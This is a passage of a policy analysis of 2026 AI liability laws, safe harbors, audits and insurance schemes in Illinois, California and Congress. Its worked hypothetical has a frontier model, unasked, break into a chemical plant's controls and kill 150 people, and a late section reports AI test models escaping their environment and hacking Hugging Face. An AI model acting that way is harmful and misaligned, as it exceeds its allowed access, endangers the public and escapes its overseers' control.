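To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. But the developer would write the protocol itself, including the level of risk at which it would act, and no outsider would have to check it. The protocol would have to explain how the developer would monitor the model after release, but the developer would only have to follow the protocol before release to qualify.

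A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Developers did not need new documents for a new model if they foresaw no material difference from one they had already evaluated. The whole law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, and developers would then lose their protection unless Congress replaced it.

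Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The company said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

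Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that the law usually holds people who carry out very dangerous activities liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement.

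The bill made little progress. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times and, on May 22, 2026, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. The bill's official history records no committee vote.

### What Illinois passed instead

Two days before SB 3444 went back to committee, senators were debating SB 315, which requires safety measures and offers no immunity. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315. It passed the Senate 52 to 5, and the governor signed it in July.

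Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the terms of the Illinois law. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

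Those penalties are small beside the harms the law is meant to prevent, since $3 million is 0.3% of $1 billion. The law also gives victims no new right to sue, and a late amendment made clear that it creates no civil liability. Schweikert traces the package of amendments to the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but doesn't say which of them wanted that clause. The law doesn't remove existing liability, however, so people harmed by an AI system in Illinois can still bring an ordinary negligence or product claim. An audit report that found a problem might help them do so.

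Most of the opposition concerned the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called them expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold exempts those firms for now, though Kudon argued that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that an early draft would have let even a next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Later amendments specified who could conduct the audits.

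### California's first version

The longest debate over an AI safe harbor took place in California. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance, sponsored SB 813, and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. Dean Ball helped develop the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). He later advised the White House on AI and then became a fellow at Fathom.

Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Certification would provide an affirmative defence, meaning a defendant could defeat a claim by proving only that an MRO had certified the product at the time of the injury. The defence would have covered all claims for personal injury and property damage except those for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification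 shield" and told clients that certification could be a "strategic asset".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) is the most detailed critique of the bill. It describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to investigate, because evidence that it knew about a danger might help prove intent.

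The committee also doubted that the certifiers (MROs) would be strict. MROs would compete for customers, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. The attorney general had to designate at least one MRO, could not modify its plan and would rely on the MRO to audit its own independence. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. Fathom accepts no donations from AI companies, but it was asking for a law that would give its own certificates legal force.

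Consumer groups and industry groups both opposed the bill, for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the defence would matter mainly when the standard was bad. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy said the developer of an armed AI drone that accidentally brought down a passenger plane would be protected even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

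The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, represented companies that might have benefited from the shield, but both objected to new certifying bodies that left out industry. The Chamber also complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague. TechNet wanted the state to use established standards organisations.

### Why the presumption was worth so little

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. According to the committee's analysis, the change responded to concerns the committee had raised, many of which the consumer groups shared. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

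This changed the bill much more than the wording suggests. The presumption protected only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars could no longer use it. It would also lapse once the injured person introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence could defeat the presumption. A presumption of care would not defeat a strict liability claim over a defective product, because that claim does not depend on carelessness. A certificate might still have impressed a jury or encouraged a cheap settlement, but it would have given the developer little legal protection.

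Even that version stalled when the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025 (Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025). That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a revised bill would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and that Fathom was looking for other states to introduce similar bills.

### The law California signed

When SB 813 returned in January 2026, it no longer contained the presumption. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed it and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). Consumer lawyers had won their main point, but they and the business groups were still listed as opponents. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint was fair, because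 the scheme still relied on developers volunteering for scrutiny but no longer offered them much in return.

Legal protection came back in a much weaker form on July 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists an amendment under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The committee attributes the amendment only to "stakeholder feedback", so it is unclear who asked for it.

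The Chamber of Commerce influenced another part of the bill. It argued that the seven-member commission then proposed could not master AI in fields as different as health care and transport, and the final text gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The Senate approved that text 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and the Business Software Alliance opposed it because it feared California would create a separate system of standards.

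The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire an IVO. If a developer is audited under a standard identified through the law and someone later sues, the court must treat the audit as relevant, but the developer cannot claim that it settles the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do much the same without a new law. The clause does not favour defendants, so a victim could presumably use an audit to show that a developer had ignored a warning.

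Which standards will count is less clear. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides who can be an IVO, but the law does not require it to write a safety standard for AI models. A court may therefore have to decide whether a particular audit followed a standard "identified under" the law.

An IVO can charge the company it assesses if the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. The IVO still has a reason to please the company, because it wants repeat business. Assessors of payment card security have the same incentive. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggested using government money or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

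The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by the start of 2029. The main uncertainty is whether developers will want the audits. The Assembly committee that reviewed the bill in July noted that California had never required independent AI audits, and that legislators had removed such a requirement from several bills, including the state's 2025 law on frontier models. Developers may still want a certificate to reassure customers or to satisfy audit requirements elsewhere.

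### How the main texts compare

| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 813, March 2025 | California SB 813, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Developers | Frontier developers | Any defendant sued over a certified product | Either side in a lawsuit |
| Claims affected | Errors in professional work | Harm to 100 people or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes | Personal injury and property damage | Any harm from AI |
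| Condition | Publish technical documents and warnings | Publish a safety protocol and report, and follow the protocol until release | Hold a certificate | Have an audit under an identified standard |
| Who checks | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance | A private certifier | A private auditor |
| What victims could still sue for | Recklessness, fraud; malpractice by the professional | Recklessness or intent | Intentional misconduct | Everything they could before |
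| How a defendant loses protection | Recklessness, or harm from a late update | Recklessness, or not meeting the conditions | Intentional misconduct, or loss of the certificate before the injury | No protection to lose; the court weighs the audit |
| Outcome | Not passed | Back in committee | Amended | Law |

### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia considered a full licensing system but settled for a report. The January 2026 draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have let a state agency license each IVO for specific risks. The agency would have had to revoke the license if a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. California's final law has no penalty this strong for a bad certifier.

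A week later the Senate's finance committee replaced the scheme with a study. Under the version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission is to examine whether risk can be measured well enough for such a system and what the system would cost, and to report by November 1, 2026. The act does not change anyone's liability. When Fathom (2026) announced the signing in April, it nevertheless called the legislation "landmark".

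Connecticut's legislature went further, passing a pilot programme in 2026 under which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. Fathom says that companies whose products pass will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which sounds much closer to California's final clause than to its original defence. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent, so the pilot is the best chance so far to learn whether developers will volunteer for an audit in return for a modest advantage in court.

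### The federal drafts

Some supporters of independent verification in Congress now want to make it compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California Assembly committee's summary, large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The federal centre overseeing the IVOs could refer problems to the attorney general. If audits were compulsory, developers would not need the incentive of a legal defence to get one.

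Fathom has also praised a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Fathom's press release, carried by Webull, the bill would license competing verifiers, hold them and the AI companies to one public standard for catastrophic risk, and let the government revoke a verifier's licence for poor work.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Under such a law, if a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the developer might have some of the protection that SB 3444 offered, without having to publish or follow a safety protocol. The law's wording would determine whether private lawsuits counted as "penalising" a developer.

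Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a wider AI bill would instead impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also end Section 230.

### Laws that make suits easier

In October 2025, before California passed SB 813, Newsom signed AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The Governor of California (2025) said the law was meant to prevent those who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability in this way. It does not make developers strictly liable, and a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

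AB 316 matters most for AI agents, which take many steps without a person approving each one. Without it, a company could argue that nobody chose the harmful act, so nobody was responsible. SB 3444 would have done the opposite by making a lack of human intervention one of the conditions for immunity.

Other proposals would create new claims. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Plaintiffs in some courts now face arguments over whether software is a product, which the act would settle. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.

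### The best case for each approach

The strongest argument for a safe harbor is that the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster the developer could never pay for. A developer worth $50 billion could pay at most 5% of the damages from a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it accepted well-checked precautions in exchange for a shield from that liability, the public would trade a weak incentive for a stronger one. Private certifiers might also update their standards faster than a legislature, as a group of academics and other AI experts argued in supporting the first version of SB 813. Freedman told Axios that certified products would still carry some risk, but less than the industry standard.

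SB 3444 does not fit this argument well. Its $1 billion threshold is far too low, because the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions and could pay for a harm of that size. It also required a promise that nobody would check. The first version of SB 813 included a check, but it shielded developers from liability for small injuries that any large developer could afford to compensate.

Opponents of safe harbors make a simpler proposal, to require the precautions and leave liability alone. The California coalition that raised the drone example suggested this in 2025. Illinois showed a year later that it was politically possible with SB 315, which requires annual audits, grants no immunity and had the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, following the example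 of the Federal Aviation Administration. Defenders of safe harbors can reply that an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with a fairly modest law, not whether its model is safe, and that companies may accept a higher standard only if they get something in return.

The argument for easier lawsuits is that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't. An auditor looks for the dangers listed in its standard, while a developer that will have to pay for any harm has a reason to look for other dangers too. Lawsuits can also compensate victims, unlike audits or fines paid to the state. This argument is most persuasive for harm that a developer could have prevented and can afford to pay for, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm.

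The argument for relying on liability alone is less persuasive for rare catastrophes. Victims of an attack might struggle to prove that an AI model made a difference, and a court could award them more than the developer owns. Insurance could make more money available, but insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks. Even with a strict liability law, legislators would therefore still have a reason to require safety checks before release.

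## How those AI designs would fare after a disaster

Suppose an engineering firm uses a frontier model to check a client's control systems. Without anyone telling it to, the model breaks into the controls of a nearby chemical plant and changes the settings. Escaping gas kills 150 people, and an explosion destroys $3 billion of property. A person who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

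The developer was careless because it never tested whether the model would break into systems outside its task. It was not reckless, though, since it had followed its published safety protocol and passed an audit. For simplicity, I assume that neither the engineers nor the plant's owner did anything wrong, and that each family can prove losses of $5 million, which brings the claims to $3.75 billion.

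### Who would pay

| Law | What the developer owes | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Nothing, if the audit led to a certificate | Nothing |
| RISE Act | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| California SB 813, as signed | $3.75 billion, if victims prove carelessness | Up to $3.75 billion |
| Ordinary negligence law | $3.75 billion, if victims prove carelessness | Up to $3.75 billion |
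| A pool modelled on nuclear power | $650 million, the same as every other member | $3.75 billion |

The RISE Act would apply only because licensed engineers were using the model to serve a client. If a bank had been using it, the developer would have no protection. A court would also have to count an unrequested break-in as an "error" in the product.

Under SB 813 as signed, the victims would do about as well as under ordinary negligence law. The developer would present the audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the families would reply that the auditor had not tested for break-ins either. Neither law guarantees payment. If the lawyers on both sides put the families' chance of winning at 60%, the case might settle for closer to $2.25 billion.

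The last row assumes a pool of five developers, $500 million of ordinary insurance, and the nuclear rule that members split the rest equally without anyone having to prove fault:

($3.75 billion − $500 million) ÷ 5 = $650 million

The American nuclear pool collects at most $165.9 million per reactor, which works because it covers 95 reactors. At that rate, five AI developers would contribute a total of $830 million, and $2.4 billion of the claims would go unpaid. An AI pool would therefore need much larger payments from each member.

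### When the hundredth person is hurt

In the chemical plant case, the property damage alone passes SB 3444's $1 billion threshold, so the developer would owe nothing even if only 99 people had died.

The casualty threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries matters in a less destructive accident. Suppose the gas kills 99 people and the explosion does $500 million of damage. The developer could owe $995 million. If one more person dies, the developer owes nothing, and the families of the first 99 lose their claims.

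Companies normally argue in court that injuries are minor, but under this rule a developer facing 95 deaths and a dozen disputed injuries would want the court to find those injuries serious. The Illinois General Assembly's text does not define "serious injury". Some injuries also take months to become serious, so families might not know at first whether they could sue, and a developer would have a reason to delay settling.

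Victims' families would also have to make odd arguments. To escape the shield, they would try to show that someone at the engineering firm had steered the model or that its actions were not criminal, while the developer would argue that its model had committed a crime on its own.

### Where each design would come under pressure

SB 3444 would face the most immediate pressure, because 150 families would learn on the same day that the law provided them no compensation. Congress took limited liability away from small passenger boats after a fire on a dive boat killed 34 people. Repeal of SB 3444 would not be certain, because AI developers have far more money and influence than dive-boat operators, but they would have to defend a law that left those families uncompensated.

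Lawyers would meanwhile look for claims the shield didn't cover. They could argue that the developer had broken its protocol, or that its carelessness amounted to recklessness. A state could sue over misleading statements about safety, as New Mexico did with Meta, although the money might go to the state instead of the families. The bill would also lapse if Congress imposed overlapping requirements, which it would be most likely to do after a disaster.

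Under the first version of SB 813, the auditor would be the weak point. Reporters and legislators would ask who had paid it and why it had missed the danger. The developer could keep its defence even if the auditor proved incompetent. Families might sue the auditor, but few auditing firms could pay $3.75 billion.

The signed version doesn't change victims' rights, so victims would have little reason to attack it. A disaster would do more damage to the audits' reputation. The law's text, as published by GovBuddy, requires the state to write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and failures to follow proper standards. It also requires the state to review its criteria "regularly" but sets no timetable, so an auditor could honestly apply an outdated standard.

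The RISE Act would create unusual opponents in the professionals who use AI. If a court decided that engineers should have supervised a model more closely, the engineers would owe damages for a fault in a product they did not build. Engineers, doctors and lawyers already have professional associations and insurers that can lobby to change the law much sooner than a newly formed group of bereaved families can.

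A pool would pay the victims, so most of the complaints would come from its members. Four careful companies would each have to pay $650 million because a competitor was careless. They would have a strong incentive to argue that the event fell outside the pool's terms, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over which events count as an insurable "AI incident".

### What insurers were offering in 2026

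Ordinary insurance would have covered only a small share of the claims from the chemical plant disaster. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found specialist AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, about 1.3% of those claims. Most AI risk fell under general, professional and cyber policies that did not mention AI.

Insurers were already trying to remove AI cover. From January 2026, they could exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policies for the American insurance industry. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

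Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a split among insurers in their approach to AI and warned that policies silent on AI could lead to disputed claims. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

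A policy that doesn't mention AI can help the policyholder, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies against the insurer. An engineering firm with an older policy might therefore be covered for a lawsuit over the model, while a firm that had just renewed might not be if its new policy excludes AI.

Trout (2026) wrote in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced. Trout also warned that insurers could suddenly withdraw cover, as they did after September 11, when they lost $32.5 billion and then reduced or stopped terrorism cover. Construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover.

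*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Many of its authors work for insurers or brokers, which would profit from this market. The paper also recommends that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying models, so this cover might still not pay for a disaster like this one.

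### Compulsory insurance and an industry mutual

A government could require developers to buy the insurance they now lack. Trout's 2025 article recommends requiring this only of the few frontier AI companies, and only for catastrophes. Each company would need at least $2 billion of coverage, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and chemical weapons.

The scope is deliberately narrow. If the law required many companies to carry $100 million in coverage for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the business and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have little independence to challenge them, so the proposal bars that kind of self-insurance.

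Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover would probably be unavailable beyond about $500 million. Even if insurers sold $2 billion of cover at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year and pay just over half of the claims after the chemical plant disaster.

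Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, probably at higher prices. A mutual would pay for its members' accidents, so it would have a reason to inspect the members and to fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for.

The nuclear industry offers some evidence that this can work. Its inspection body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by telling the board about warnings that managers had ignored, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. But American nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies when they set up that body, so they had little to lose by sharing information. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

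Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where companies long kept most incidents secret and insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers set premiums mostly by a company's size and industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium. Insurers also failed to foresee the 2019–2020 surge in ransomware, and afterwards doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

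Insurers sometimes found it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. Lawyers they supplied kept investigation findings out of written reports so that nobody could use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour with AI and prefer laws that make companies report incidents.

Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers can test an AI system by attacking it far more cheaply than they can stress a working reactor, and that even crude premiums based on size would discourage a company from deploying risky systems too widely. Trout adds that nuclear insurers once put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved much more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. That success may not carry over to AI, because reactors changed slowly and the insurers were estimating one kind of accident at one kind of plant.

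In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, law professor Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection to any insurance scheme built on strict liability. He points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If companies must insure the same injuries again, their customers pay for both policies, the second through higher prices. This is a reasonable concern for people hurt by a product they chose to buy, but less so for people living near the chemical plant, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

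None of these schemes is easy to combine with an immunity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), submitted to a California policy group, says that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under SB 3444, a careful developer would have no reason to pay $200 million a year to insure against claims that the law already barred.

### The state as insurer of last resort

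Some losses would be too large for any private pool. Trout estimates that insurers would provide at most about $20 billion for one company. The government would probably face demands to help the victims of a larger disaster even if it had never promised to, so it could at least charge developers in advance.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the run's computing power and estimated danger. The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would also predict what the others would say, and experts would earn extra for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

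A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its fee. Trout's remedy is to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answer, so that lying would mainly help its competitors. Developers could still agree to lie for each other, and the proposal relies on heavy fines and whistleblower rewards to prevent that.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the programme would have an expiry date. This is a more careful design than the old nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a plant's power output and so did not reward safe operation. But the fees would depend on a survey of experts, so they will be wrong if the experts all misjudge a danger that has never occurred, even if they answer honestly.

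A badly priced backstop can also make companies less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a "straight subsidy", has had this effect. And a catastrophe large enough to destroy the government would leave nobody to pay the claims.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a critic of SB 3444, wants to use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of much larger ones. Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* because most of the expected harm from AI may come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

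Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose the release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller, related accident. A court could add $10 billion in punitive damages in the smaller case. A 1 in 10 chance of paying that would cost the developer $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer would have a reason to reduce the larger risk before any accident happened.

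The chemical plant disaster might qualify, since a model that breaks into one industrial site without instructions could cause more harm elsewhere. Under existing law, the families would be unlikely to win punitive damages from a developer that was merely careless. They would have no case at all under SB 3444, so a court could not award punitive damages.

The scheme depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the related accident in the example had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the court would have to award $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay either. Weil concedes that the approach would not work well if companies expected few warning signs before a catastrophe.

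Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a risk and suggests awarding large punitive damages only where preventing the small harm would also make the large one less likely. That makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to decide whether the two harms are linked in this way, and AI researchers may disagree about that.

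Trout also objects that using punitive damages in this way would be new and might be unconstitutional, and that different juries could reach wildly different figures. A developer facing such an unpredictable penalty might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes more recent work by Weil, which combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would make victims of smaller accidents more likely to receive the compensation they had won.

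### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are under central control and cause distinct disasters. The paper replies that its comparison is with power stations. But power stations differ from AI in the same ways, because each has a known operator and location, and a meltdown is hard to miss.

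Reactors also have one main use, while businesses use the same AI model to write software, advise patients and run machinery. An inspector can learn what usually goes wrong at a reactor, but an insurer covering a general-purpose model has to consider uses that even its developer doesn't know about.

It can be hard to tell whether AI was involved in an accident. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a criminal who uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack. The victim may never learn that a model was used. A radiation leak leaves better evidence of its source, though in nuclear cases it has been hard to prove that radiation caused a particular person's illness. A scheme that compensates victims without proof of fault would still require proof that a model contributed to the harm, and the developer might hold the only records.

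Many losses could also occur at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses. One defect could therefore harm thousands of customers on the same day, and a weakness common to several models could hit most of a pool's members. After Three Mile Island, other utilities could still sell electricity and collect money from customers. But if a government ordered every AI developer to switch off its models after a disaster, the pool might lose much of its income just as victims began to file claims.

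Unlike a reactor's owner, an AI developer can lose control of its technology when someone copies a file. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards. SB 3444 would require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but neither a developer nor its auditor can inspect a stolen copy. If the law sent all claims to the developer, the developer would pay for conduct it could no longer prevent. Otherwise, victims might have only an unknown thief to sue.

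The speed of change may be the largest difference. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete by themselves doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly sixteen times longer in the almost sixteen months between the signing of California's SB 813 and the deadline for its auditing criteria. One existing standard for AI agents requires new performance tests every quarter, which is a more realistic schedule. Even frequent tests will miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

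### The first political responses to AI harm

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. His death was one of several that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent several kinds of harmful output, including encouragement of self-harm.

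*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated over the bill and then supported it. A year earlier, the company had favoured efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The deaths helped produce a law that increased companies' liability, but California had no AI shield for the industry to defend. The harm also emerged case by case, unlike a disaster that kills 150 people in a day.

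The event closest to the chemical plant scenario happened in July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to report serious incidents, did not apply, because the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

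On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI asked for monitoring and stronger security, neither of which would give victims a new right to compensation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed an earlier and stronger bill, which would have clarified developers' liability for some catastrophes.

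The hack also exposed a gap in SB 3444, which was then five months old. The shield's conditions are written for a model the developer has already released, and the bill does not explain how they apply to one that causes harm before release. But the hack led to no deaths or large claims, so nobody had much reason to fight over who should pay.

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They planned bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and might also clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The report named no specific bill, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass. Even if a bill became law, it would only show how legislators treat an industry that has no general federal shield. Removing a shield that companies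 have already planned and invested around could be much harder.
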